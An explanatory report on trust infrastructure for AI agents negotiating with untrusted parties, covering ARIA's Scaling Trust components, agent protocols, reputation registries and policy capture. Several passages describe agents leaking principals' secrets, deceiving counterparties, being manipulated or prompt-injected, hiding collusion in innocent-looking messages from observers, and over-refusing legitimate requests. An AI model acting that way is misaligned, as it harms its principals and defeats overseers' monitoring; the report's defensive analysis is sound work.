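# Trust infrastructure for AI agents: capturing requirements, negotiating terms, generating protocols and verifying compliance between parties that do not trust each other

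## The problem and the parts of a solution

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as reading messages, searching for information, calling other software, making offers and making payments. Most agents so far have served only the person talking to them. Companies and individuals now send agents to deal with outsiders, who may send agents too. Trust infrastructure is the set of shared tools and rules that let such parties interact safely without relying on each other's good faith. People have long had a version of it in contracts, escrow accounts, auditors and courts, but only parts of it exist for agents.

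An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The counterparty is the person, company or other agent it deals with, whose honesty cannot be taken for granted. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists products that already work this way. Pine AI, where Li works, makes phone calls for its customers to negotiate bills, cancel subscriptions and pursue complaints, and Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices. Anthropic's *Project Deal* put agents on both sides. For one week, its Claude models bought and sold goods for employees of the company's San Francisco office, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that no human approved the deals along the way. The employees were colleagues, so they had reasons to behave well that strangers lack.

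### When the other side has its own interests

An agent with a single user can treat every request as one to satisfy. Li and Shi show how the same habit fails when an agent negotiates the sale of a used car. The seller tells her agent to ask for $15,000, to accept no less than $12,000, and to reveal neither that minimum nor her eagerness to sell. The buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, and the agent truthfully answers $12,000. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500. The agent accepts, although this is below the seller's minimum, and adds that she is "pretty motivated". Its replies weaken her position in any bargaining that remains.

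The parties' goals conflict, so each fact an agent leaks hurts its principal. *Loyal Agents* (2026), which trains agents to protect their principals, counts information as leaked if the other party could recover it from the agent's reply and use it to pressure or out-negotiate the principal. By this test, the remark about motivation is a leak even though it contains no figure.

The counterparty may also lie, even if its principal did not tell it to. *Trilemma* (2026) studies agents that act for users with conflicting goals and are told to cooperate but given no explicit payoff. It reports that the conflicting demands often led the agents to deceive or to disclose private information. Manipulation can also work without any falsehood. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, warns that language models may give way to persuasion, to hostile framing, or to an extreme opening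 figure that pulls the bargaining towards it. It adds that the cryptographic signatures agents now use to identify themselves do not show what an agent has authority to agree to.

### A clinic, a laboratory and four ways to go wrong

Suppose a clinic holds the records of 8,000 patients and a laboratory holds a list of 300 people taking part in a trial. The laboratory wants to know how many of its participants are the clinic's patients, but neither side may see the other's list. This task is a form of private set intersection, and good methods for it exist, but a small clinic is unlikely to have anyone who can choose one and set it up. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues that private data-sharing in general takes bespoke legal agreements and specialist tools that large drug companies can afford but clinics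 cannot.

How much protection the clinic needs depends on its threat model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a threat model as a statement of what needs protecting, who the adversaries might be and what they can do. Cryptographers would consider three types of behaviour by the laboratory.

An honest laboratory follows the agreed steps and does not try to learn anything beyond the answer. The clinic could send such a laboratory its list and ask it to count the matches and delete the file. The only risks would be accidents and theft by outsiders.

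An honest-but-curious laboratory also follows every step, but it keeps whatever it receives and learns what it can. Sending it hashed patient numbers, a common shortcut, does not protect the clinic's list. A hash function turns each number into a scrambled code with no direct way back, but if patient numbers have ten digits, there are at most ten billion of them. The laboratory can hash them all, match the results to the clinic's codes and recover the whole list while still following the protocol.

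A malicious laboratory breaks the rules when it benefits from doing so. It may send malformed messages, stop as soon as it has its answer, or lie about its own list. If it submits one real name and 299 invented ones, the total shows whether that one person is a patient. Tamper-proof cryptography does not prevent this, because even an honest go-between would count the list it received. The clinic needs evidence about the list itself, such as a signature from the trial's sponsor. In the questions and answers for ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, "adversarial" covers, more broadly, any parties with opposing interests, so an adversarial counterparty in ARIA's documents may be entirely honest.

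The clinic's own agent can fail the clinic under all three. Say the laboratory's agent politely asks for ten sample records to check that the formats match, and the clinic's agent sends them. The cryptography was never used, so nobody had to attack it. Li and Shi sort such failures into six kinds: an agent may reveal a withheld fact, concede under pressure, signal weakness, write the secret into a document, mishandle a third party's confidences, or refuse its own principal's legitimate requests. They include refusal because an agent that refuses everything leaks nothing but is useless.

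The study tested 13 models in 36 such situations under three sets of instructions, with other language models as the main judges of harm to the principal. Nine models each did harm in at most 19.5% of trials, three did harm in at least 53.6%, and one fell in between. The three worst did harm mostly by refusing. They failed a legitimate request in 67% of trials and leaked information in 3%. The nine better models leaked information in 12% of trials, which would be a poor record for an agent with access to patient files. Makers have since replaced some of these models, including GPT-5, so the figures are a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how often they happen now.

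Prompt injection combines the two problems, because a malicious counterparty causes the agent to fail. The attacker places text in a model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. This text can be written into a message or hidden in a document that the agent will read. The flattery and false urgency in Li and Shi's tests are different because they contain no command for a filter to detect.

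### Four components

ARIA's £49.8 million programme divides the missing infrastructure into four components and defines each by its inputs and outputs.

| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement capture | A principal's loose wishes | A security policy |
| Negotiation | The parties' separate security policies | A joint policy |
| Security reasoning | The joint policy | A protocol |
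| Reporting | The execution trace | A report |

Requirement capture, which the thesis calls requirement gathering, turns a principal's loose wishes into a security policy, a precise statement of what the agent may do, reveal and accept on the principal's behalf. "Be careful with patient data" is too vague to be a security policy, but "Send no patient number outside the clinic" is closer because a program can check a message against it.

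The joint policy is derived from the parties' separate security policies and contains the terms they have all accepted. Much of a party's own policy never appears in it. For example, the car seller's $12,000 minimum limits which deals she will accept, but the contract doesn't include it.

A protocol is a step-by-step procedure that specifies who sends what to whom, when, and what happens next, including if a message fails to arrive. ARIA suggests that security reasoning may itself need three parts. A protocol designer would first describe the ideal functionality, which is what a perfectly trusted third party would compute and reveal. For the clinic and the laboratory, that party would take both lists, tell the laboratory the total and reveal nothing else to anyone. A cryptography solver would then find a real protocol that does the same job without the third party, and prove it secure. The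 proof must show that an attacker can achieve nothing against the real protocol that they could not also achieve against the ideal one. An implementer would then write the code.

The execution trace is the record of what the parties sent, computed and did during the interaction. The report is a short statement to a principal of whether everyone kept the terms, backed by evidence from the trace. This part is the least settled of the four. ARIA had not fixed a format for the trace when it answered applicants' questions, and its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes only one tool under this heading, an auditor that compares a protocol's specification with its code. That check is useful, but it happens before anything has run, so it involves no trace.

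In the clinic's case, requirement capture has to turn a manager's "help them with the study, but keep our patients private" into rules: the agent may release a total, must never release a name or number, and must reject any list of fewer than 100 people. The laboratory's agent needs its own policy. Negotiation has to settle what the two policies leave open, such as which identifier to match on, whether the clinic also learns the total, how often the laboratory may ask, and whether it may see a total small enough to identify individuals. Security reasoning has to produce a procedure and working code that give the laboratory the agreed total and nothing more, even if one side is curious or malicious. Reporting has to give the manager a statement such as "the laboratory learned one total, from a list of 300 names that the sponsor had signed", with evidence that an outsider can check without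 seeing either list.

ARIA calls the division "a useful abstraction rather than necessarily the right split of components", and expects some tools to combine several of them. The order is also looser than the table suggests. A negotiating agent may meet a question its policy doesn't cover and have to go back to its principal, and the parties may agree on terms that no practical protocol can deliver. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) divides the problem differently. One layer of its design writes established negotiation procedures as constraints on the messages agents may send, and another checks the messages as they pass and repairs violations. People choose the procedure beforehand, so the agents don't have to invent a protocol, and checking happens during the interaction instead of after it. However, the design covers only procedures that someone has already written down. ARIA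 wants agents that can handle new cases, and plans to test them in the Arena, a set of open competitions scheduled for early 2027, according to the programme page of ARIA's *Scaling Trust*.

### What can take the place of good faith

Secure multi-party computation uses cryptography to let parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give the example of hospitals that estimate an average recovery time without pooling their records. The result itself can still reveal inputs. If the total were 300 out of 300, the laboratory would learn that every participant is a patient.

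A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The laboratory could use one to prove that the sponsor had signed every entry on its list, without showing the clinic any entry.

A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a program from the machine's owner. Both sides could send encrypted lists to such a machine, where a small program would decrypt them, count the matches and release the total. Before sending anything, the clinic would ask for attestation, which is evidence signed by the hardware showing which program it is running. Attestation does not show that the program is free of mistakes. ARIA judges that secure hardware is already practical but gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, which remains too slow or costly for many uses.

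A credible commitment is a promise that is impossible or too costly to break, and the other side can check that this is so. ARIA's examples include erasing data in a way that others can verify. Another example would be a deposit that the laboratory forfeits if it breaks the terms.

Even two honest programs can be incompatible, for instance when each waits for the other to send first. A choreography is one program that describes the whole interaction. A compiler derives each party's program from it, so every send on one side has a matching receive on the other.

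### Coordination apart from alignment and intelligence

ARIA argues that useful agents must be aligned with their principals' preferences, intelligent enough for the task, and able to coordinate with others whose aims and information differ. It claims that work on coordination can go ahead separately, even with "'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents". It also tells applicants that Scaling Trust is not an AI safety programme.

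The claim is sound for the counterparty's agent. Cryptographers have designed protocols against malicious parties since the 1980s, and a misaligned counterparty agent is one such party. If the clinic and the laboratory use a protocol that is secure against malicious parties, the clinic's list stays hidden whatever the laboratory's agent tries to do.

The claim is weaker for a party's own agent. The clinic's agent interprets the manager's wishes and agrees to the terms, and if it gets them wrong, a flawless protocol will enforce the wrong terms. ARIA's questions about requirement gathering include how to avoid loss of control when an agent's goals are misspecified, which is an alignment problem inside the first component. The leaks that Li and Shi measured would occur in the second, negotiation. Good design can reduce how much the clinic depends on its agent. If only the counting software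 can open the patient file, the negotiating agent has no records to give away, though it could still agree to bad terms.

Work on coordination would still be necessary even if agents were better aligned. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, through collusion or failures that spread from one agent to the next. They add that agents can hide collusion in messages that look innocent even to an observer who sees all of them. If they are right, someone could check a complete execution trace, find that every message followed the protocol, and still not know what the agents were telling each other.

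## What today's agent protocols provide and what they leave out

Developers already have open protocols for connecting agents to software, to one another and to payment systems. Each of these protocols is a published standard that everyone adopts unchanged. Security reasoning would instead have to produce a new procedure to fit each agreement.

### Tools and messages

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives agents a common way to use outside software such as a calendar or a database. An MCP server lists its tools and the inputs each one takes, the agent's side sends a request naming a tool, and the server returns a result. The current version came out on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits above 400 million, a fourfold rise this year. Downloads include repeat and automated installations,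 so the figure reflects MCP's popularity with developers better than it reflects the number of agents using it.

Most of the July revision concerns running MCP at scale. Under earlier versions, an agent opened a session with one machine, which had to store the session's state. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any machine in a cluster can answer, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Some changes also affect trust. A server may now prompt the user only while it is working on a request from the user's side. The agent's software must also check which login service issued a response, which helps prevent attacks that pass one service off as another. Shared labels let operators follow a request across several systems, although each company still keeps its own logs and could alter them.

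These measures protect access to a tool but do not limit what the tool's owner does with the data it receives. For example, the clinic's agent could send all 8,000 patient records to the laboratory's matching tool over a secure connection.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents exchange tasks and messages over an encrypted, mutually authenticated connection. Each agent publishes an AgentCard, a file at a known web address that gives its identity, skills and contact details, which other agents read before connecting. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, point out that A2A does not verify what a card claims and leaves vetting to whoever deploys it. That suits a company whose agents deal with known suppliers, because it can admit only those on an approved list, but under A2A alone an agent dealing with a stranger has only the stranger's own claims to rely on.

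### One purchase under a signed mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts part of a principal's instructions into a form that the other party can check. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, says it is needed because payment systems assume that a person is present at the checkout and offer little support for authority delegated to software. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the alliance. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the donation as a way to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. The specification is at version 0.2. In July 2026, the software vendor Lumar's tracking page, *AP2*, described adoption as "early pilots".

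AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for a purchase of limited-edition sneakers. The buyer wants her agent to buy them while she is away, so she approves two documents, called mandates, before she leaves. The Checkout Mandate permits one pair of a particular shoe, in women's size 9, from one named shop. The Payment Mandate sets a ceiling of $200, names the same shop as the only payee, and contains a hash of the Checkout Mandate so that the permission to pay cannot be used for a different order. Both mandates expire after an hour. They also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them would still need the agent's private key to use them.

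The agent drafts the mandates, but the buyer approves them on a screen called a "trusted surface". AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this screen to run on deterministic code, with no language model. AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key, instead of the buyer signing with hers, after she has approved.

Once the agent has filled a cart, the shop signs a checkout listing the shoes, the $199 price, the shipping policy and 30-day returns. The agent signs a final version of each mandate, tied by hash to that checkout. A credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks that the signatures are valid, that $199 is within the ceiling and that the shop is an allowed payee. It then issues a payment token. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate is valid, that it refers to the checkout the shop signed, and that the cart meets the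 buyer's constraints. The payment processor confirms that the token covers this order, and the processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

Checking a cart gets harder when the buyer allows alternatives. In another of AP2's examples, the buyer asks for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with a red pair of shoes and a blue pair must fail, though either would be acceptable alone. The documentation suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem. The shop's software links each requirement to every item in the cart that could satisfy it, then finds the largest number of matches possible without exceeding the quantity of any requirement or item. The cart passes if that number equals both the quantity the buyer asked for and the quantity in the cart. Here both quantities are two, but only one match is possible because neither item can satisfy the requirement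 for socks, so the cart fails.

The split into two mandates also protects the buyer's bargaining position. The $200 ceiling is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the payment companies, while the shop receives the Checkout Mandate. AP2 allows a shop to process its own payments, which weakens this protection.

AP2 does not cover how the agent turns the buyer's wishes into a mandate. If she asks for trail running shoes and the agent writes down a fashion sneaker, every later check will pass, and the only safeguard is that she reads the screen herself. Nobody checks whether the deal is good, either. If the shop's agent persuades hers to go from $150 to $199, the purchase still satisfies the mandate because the price is within her ceiling. Hu and Rong make the general point that a mandate proves that a purchase was authorized, not that the reasoning behind it was sound.

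AP2 does not check other terms because it has no constraints for them. Version 0.2 defines two constraints on the checkout, covering shops and items, and eight on the payment, including ones for amount, budget and date. None covers returns, delivery times or what the shop does with the buyer's data. Developers can define new constraints, but a shop can only enforce those its software supports. The receipts record that checkout and payment succeeded, but not whether the shoes arrived. They would help in a dispute, but AP2 leaves others to handle it.

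AP2 requires an agent not to present the same open mandates for a second order unless the first was rejected. This safeguard depends on the agent's compliance, even though AP2 elsewhere treats an agent as a potential attacker. A credential provider that keeps a record of used mandates could detect a second purchase.

AP2 also does not include bargaining. It works inside a commerce protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), whose specification describes a "negotiation" step. According to UCP, AP2 mandates are used only if the business and the shopping platform both list them as a supported feature. The step matches features, and the parties could complete it without discussing any terms of the sale.

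### Payments and registries for strangers

x402 lets an agent pay for a web service without opening an account. Its name comes from an old web status code, 402, meaning "Payment Required". The service answers a request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a payment attached. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which a mandate supplies the authority and x402 moves the money. As *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes, anyone can link a claim of payment to a particular blockchain transaction. The transaction shows that the money moved, but the buyer still needs some other reason to expect a good service.

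ERC-8004 is meant to supply one. It is a standard that defines three public registries for Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number that points to a description file. The Reputation Registry stores ratings from clients. The Validation Registry is for independent checks, in which a validator might repeat the agent's work, examine a cryptographic proof or rely on attestation from secure hardware.

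The first two went live on Ethereum in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May and looked for Sybil behaviour, in which one operator poses as many independent users.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
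| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registrations are therefore placeholders. On Ethereum, operators created almost half of them in batches of up to 182. The ratings are also weak evidence. One client may score uptime and another success rate, so the numbers do not share a scale, and a single entry can shift an agent's aggregate score. Reviewers can attach proof of payment but don't have to. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation at about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. They inferred which reviewers were Sybils from patterns of behaviour and may have flagged some honest ones, but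 the low cost and the missing proof of payment are problems whoever wrote the reviews.

Another weakness is that each ERC-8004 identity is a token its holder can sell, so a buyer could acquire an identity with a good record and use it for a different agent. The Validation Registry might have given clients firmer evidence, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it. They sent their findings and suggested changes to the standard's proposers. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of the wider field, likewise finds mostly local protocols, architectural proposals and single-purpose prototypes.

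### Reasons to trust an unknown agent

Ratings are one of six grounds for trust that Hu and Rong compare, and the clinic could look for any of them in the laboratory's agent.

- **Claim:** the agent's description of itself, as on an AgentCard. It costs nothing to publish and nothing to fake.
- **Credential** (Hu and Rong call it a "brief"): a signed statement from a third party, such as a regulator's confirmation that the laboratory holds a licence. It is hard to forge, but it can stay valid after the laboratory's conduct has changed.
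- **Reputation:** the experience of earlier partners. It covers qualities that nobody can prove, such as promptness. It cannot prevent a first offence, and an agent can behave well on small jobs in order to cheat on a large one.
- **Proof:** evidence such as attestation or a zero-knowledge proof, which the clinic can check without knowing the laboratory's history. It shows that a program ran as specified, even if the specification was harmful.
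- **Stake:** a forfeitable deposit. It deters only if someone can detect the breach and the deposit exceeds the gain from cheating.
- **Constraint:** a technical limit on what the other agent can do, whatever it intends. If the limit is too tight, the agent becomes useless, and software that enforces limits can have flaws.

Hu and Rong conclude that none of these is enough alone. They would let agents answer harmless public queries based on claims and credentials, and require proofs, deposits and strict limits as the possible harm grows. They say reputation could help rank candidates but should never replace a safety check. They compare designs but test none of them. They credit ERC-8004 with proof and stake because of its Validation Registry, but Xiong and colleagues could not find that registry in use six months later.

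*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as an agent's public record and trust as the private threshold a client sets for a particular task. An agent can inflate its record by accepting only easy work, so even honest ratings may be a poor guide to how it would handle patient files.

Most of these grounds also depend on knowing who is behind an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines identity binding as authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. Binding gives an injured party someone to pursue, and it can help show that an agent made a contract on its principal's behalf. An agent can have both an AgentCard and a blockchain number without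 being bound to an identity in this way.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without registering every agent in advance. An investigator places a distinctive phrase or idea, called a canary, in material the agent will read, and the company that runs the model searches its records for the canary. Canaries based on meaning survive paraphrasing, and in the study's tests an owner who tried to filter them out also made the agent worse at its task. But the method needs the company's cooperation, and an agent running on its owner's hardware would leave no such records.

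Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as shared systems outside the agents themselves, comparable to traffic lights and speed cameras rather than driver training. Its first function is attributing actions to agents and their users, which includes identity binding. The second is shaping interactions, and the third is responding to harm, which includes incident reports and rollbacks that undo an agent's actions. Today's protocols offer little for responding to harm. AP2 produces evidence for a dispute and ERC-8004 accepts complaints, but neither reverses a transaction. Chan and colleagues observe that rollbacks would be useful even if few adopted them, whereas a communication protocol helps only when both sides use it.

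Chan and colleagues' list overlaps only partly with ARIA's four components. ARIA has no separate component for identity, while Chan and colleagues mostly leave out requirement capture because they treat goal specification as work on the agent itself.

### Individual drafts at the IETF

Some of the missing parts appear in drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and an individual draft has no standing as a standard. It expires after six months unless its author renews it, and it carries a notice that others should cite it only as "work in progress". The three drafts below have one author each.

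*Agent Trust Negotiation* (Somoza, 2026) comes closest to a joint policy. Each agent presents signed documents stating what it is willing to do, who authorized it, and what software it runs. The two agents then compute the intersection of their permissions, time windows and other limits, and sign a receipt recording it. If the clinic allowed ten queries a month and the laboratory wanted twenty, the result would be ten. However, an intersection cannot find trades, such as more queries in return for a higher minimum list size. A party would also have to keep any secret limit out of the document it shows. Somoza states that the protocol leaves evidence of what the agents agreed, for others to audit, but does not enforce policy.

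The draft *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) borrows from credit rating. It sorts agents into verified, self-declared and experimental tiers, and adds a signed trust score between 0 and 1. It standardizes the score's format but leaves the calculation to competing providers, so two agents may have the same score calculated in quite different ways. Hood describes it as an early draft with placeholders.

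*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) specifies how to calculate a trust score out of 100. Verified code, successful transactions, consistent behaviour, length of service and absence of anomalies each contribute up to 20 points. An agent with 80 points may spend up to $50,000 in one payment. A newcomer with full marks on everything except length of service already has 80, so the main obstacle is a series of waiting periods totalling 51 days, which a patient fraudster could wait out. The draft says that 90 days of inactivity effectively drops an agent to the lowest level, but under its formula an agent with full marks and the maximum bonus would lose only 30 of its 130 points and still score 100. The draft's expiry date is 26 September 2026.

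Stronger tools exist for delegation within a single organization. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes SAGA, a research system with a formally analyzed design, in which a central provider enforces policies on agents. SAGA works only if everyone trusts the provider, and the clinic and the laboratory may not have one they both trust.

### Coverage of the four components

Transport is the best covered of these functions. Payment authority has a detailed specification, but it has been little used so far. Identity is weaker than the many registries and credentials suggest, because a key or ID number can persist for years without being traceable to a responsible person.

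The clinic and the laboratory could find each other through A2A, call each other's tools through MCP and pay a fee through x402. None of these protocols would let them count the patients they share without exposing a patient list, because each supplies a fixed procedure for its own purpose and cannot generate another. The table compares the protocols and drafts with ARIA's components.

| Protocol or draft | Requirement capture | Negotiation | Security reasoning | Reporting |
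|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | None | Matches versions and features | Fixed procedure for tool calls | Labels for tracing requests, without proof |
| A2A | None | Carries messages but sets no terms | Fixed procedure for messages | Each company's own logs |
| AP2 | Format for signed limits, but no method for deriving them | None | Fixed procedure for purchases | Signed receipts for checkout and payment |
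| x402 | None | None; the service states a price | Fixed procedure for payment | Record of the payment |
| ERC-8004 | None | None | None | Ratings; no validation registry in use by May 2026 |
| Agent Trust Negotiation (draft) | Format for declared limits | Intersection of declared limits | None | Signed receipt of the terms, not of what followed |
| AGTP-TRUST (draft) | None | None | None | Signed score of past behaviour |
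| Agent payment trust (draft) | None; the score sets spending limits | None | Fixed identity check | Linked, signed transaction records |

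## Capturing requirements: from loose wishes to a security policy

AP2 gives a buyer a format for her instructions, but she and her agent must work out what to put in it. Requirement capture covers that work, including in dealings far less standard than buying shoes. ARIA asks whether an agent can, "with minimal communication", help users discover their own policies, fill in what they left out and resolve inconsistencies.

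The agent collects the principal's goals, lists the information and actions at stake, and looks for gaps and contradictions. It asks the principal about the ones that matter, writes the answers as formal rules, and tests the rules on concrete cases that it shows to the principal. It may have to repeat earlier steps, because a test case can reveal a gap that nobody had noticed.

### Finding what the principal left out

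The clinic's manager has said, "help them with the study, but keep our patients private". The information at stake includes patients' names, numbers and diagnoses, and the total that the laboratory wants. Possible actions include counting matches, releasing the total, sending files and answering later questions. Comparing the manager's goals with these lists reveals a contradiction. The total is itself information about patients, so if "private" means that nothing about them may leave the clinic, the agent cannot help with the study. The manager also has not said whether the laboratory may pass the total on, or what to do if the total is two.

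An agent can look for such gaps systematically using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information should fit the setting the information came from. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) lists five features of a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it passes. A change in any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Suppose a patient tells the clinic her diagnosis so that it can treat her. Few people would object if the clinic sent the diagnosis to a specialist for the same purpose. If the clinic sends it to the laboratory, both the recipient and the purpose have changed, and the agent needs to know whether she consented. The agent can try to fill in all five features for each flow, and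 each one it cannot fill in is a candidate question.

Norms can also supply default answers, but they describe only what most people expect. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant that asks for a phone number to confirm a booking. Most people would find this acceptable, but a user who rarely shares anything might refuse.

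Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, measured how much missing details matter. They took 763 scenarios where information should not be shared from two existing benchmarks, and added a matching scenario for each where sharing was fine. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer ones) were then asked whether sharing was okay, yes or no. When the question was worded neutrally, a yes was right 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, but the models approved only 63% to 76% of the scenarios where sharing was fine. Asking them to consider privacy norms made them more cautious. On one benchmark, the share of acceptable scenarios that Claude approved fell from 75% to 33%.

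Many of the mistakes came from missing facts. In one scenario, an insurance agent sends clients' details to a coworker in a Slack message. Gemini wrongly approved this because it assumed the company had secured the channel. Two of the researchers read a sample of the models' explanations and sorted the assumptions into nine kinds, including consent, purpose, the suitability of the channel, and the authority of the sender and recipient. They then had a model add facts to the scenarios. On the larger benchmark, Gemini's F1 score, which combines the two measures above, stayed at 77% when the added detail was neutral but averaged 91% when the facts were of the nine kinds.

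Real questions would probably bring smaller gains, because Yi and colleagues had the model write facts that agreed with the correct answer, whereas a real principal may answer vaguely or give facts that change the correct answer. They also found that adding the kind of fact a model's explanation had assumed helped no more than adding another kind. A model's account of why it hesitates may therefore be a poor guide to what it should ask. Facts about consent helped all three models most on the larger benchmark, so a fixed checklist that starts with consent may be a better guide.

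Developers can also train models to make these judgments. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* reports that training on about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without hurting task performance. This training improves an agent's guesses, but the agent cannot learn from it whether the clinic's patients signed a consent form.

### Choosing which questions to ask

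Suppose six yes/no points remain open, which allows 2⁶ = 64 different policies. The agent could fill in a default for each. If each default has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the agent would get the policy wrong nearly half the time.

However, six questions are more than the uncertainty warrants. A bit is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss, so six points with no good defaults would carry six bits. A point with a 90% default carries only −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, and six of them carry about 2.8. In principle, the agent could do better by first asking, "Are all six of these right?" The chance of a yes is nearly even, which makes this an efficient first question, provided the principal reads the list.

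Bits measure uncertainty but not consequences. The agent should ask about the requirements where a wrong default would do the most harm, weighted by the probability that the default is wrong. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Open point | Chance the default is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the laboratory see a total below ten? | 10% | £50,000 | £5,000 |
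| May the laboratory ask again next month? | 10% | £500 | £50 |
| Should the clinic also learn the total? | 50% | £20 | £10 |

If each interruption costs £25 of the manager's time, the agent should ask about small totals and repeat queries but use a default for the clinic's own copy, even though that question is the most uncertain of the three. Errors in the defaults are also unlikely to be independent, because a manager who is stricter than expected on one point will probably be stricter on others. One answer can therefore correct several defaults.

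Ninety percent may be optimistic. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an assistant could share in everyday situations, then predicted their answers. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the predictions were right 66.9% of the time. At that rate, six independent defaults would all be right about 9% of the time. Accuracy reached 85.1% when the system combined a person's own history with the choices of similar people, which would make all six right about 38% of the time. It rose to 94.4% when only the highest-confidence predictions were counted. The study covered personal data such as health, finance and entertainment, so an agent drafting a clinic's policy might do better or worse.

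An agent can sometimes infer a user's answer to a new request from her earlier decisions. Flemings and colleagues' ARIEL system looks for an earlier decision that logically implies the new one. If a user let a bank have her full social security number to open an account, she would presumably let the same bank have part of it for the same purpose. If no earlier decision implies an answer, ARIEL asks her. It uses a language model to rank the data by sensitivity and fixed rules to reach a decision, so she can see which earlier decision it relied on. ARIEL's error in F1 score on requests the user would approve was up to 40.6% lower than that of a language model that was shown the same history and left to decide. The tests assumed that nobody had designed a request to deceive the agent, which a clinic dealing with an unknown laboratory cannot assume.

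### Three rules for the clinic

Once the agent has its answers, it needs to write them in a form that software can check. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, is one such form. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action on a resource, and may add conditions. Cedar uses the word "principal" for whoever makes the request, which here means the clinic's agent and not the manager. The clinic's three rules could look like this:

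```
permit (principal == Agent::"clinic",
        action == Action::"releaseTotal",
        resource)
when { context.recipient == Organization::"laboratory" };

forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"sendFile",
        resource)
when { resource.identifiesPatients &&
       context.recipient != Organization::"clinic" };

forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"releaseTotal",
        resource)
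when { resource.listSize < 100 };
```

The agent may release a total to the laboratory. Nobody may send files outside the clinic if they identify patients. Nobody may release a total calculated from a list of fewer than 100 people. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" always overrides a "permit". The ban on sending files changes nothing at first, because no rule permits sending any. It becomes useful if someone later adds a broad permission, such as letting the agent send files to research partners.

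The five features of contextual integrity fit fairly easily into these rules. The sender is the requester, the resource includes the information's type and subject, and the context includes the recipient and the terms.

The agent can now test the rules by showing the manager what they would do.

| Case | Result under the rules | Manager's response |
|---|---|---|
| 300 names, 41 matches | Release the total | Agrees |
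| The laboratory asks for ten sample records | Refuse | Agrees |
| 60 names | Refuse | Agrees |
| 300 names, one match | Release the total | Objects |

The manager objects to the single match because the laboratory may be able to identify the patient. The minimum list size was meant to prevent this, but the laboratory can meet it by padding its list with invented names. The agent can add a minimum total and require the sponsor's signature on the list. It could also use a solver, a program that analyzes all possible requests at once, to compare two drafts of the policy and find a request that one allows and the other refuses. The manager then only has to judge that request.

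Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so a rule such as "one query a month" works only if other software counts the queries and supplies the number. The rules also don't specify which of several acceptable deals the clinic would prefer, and its agent will need that information when it negotiates.

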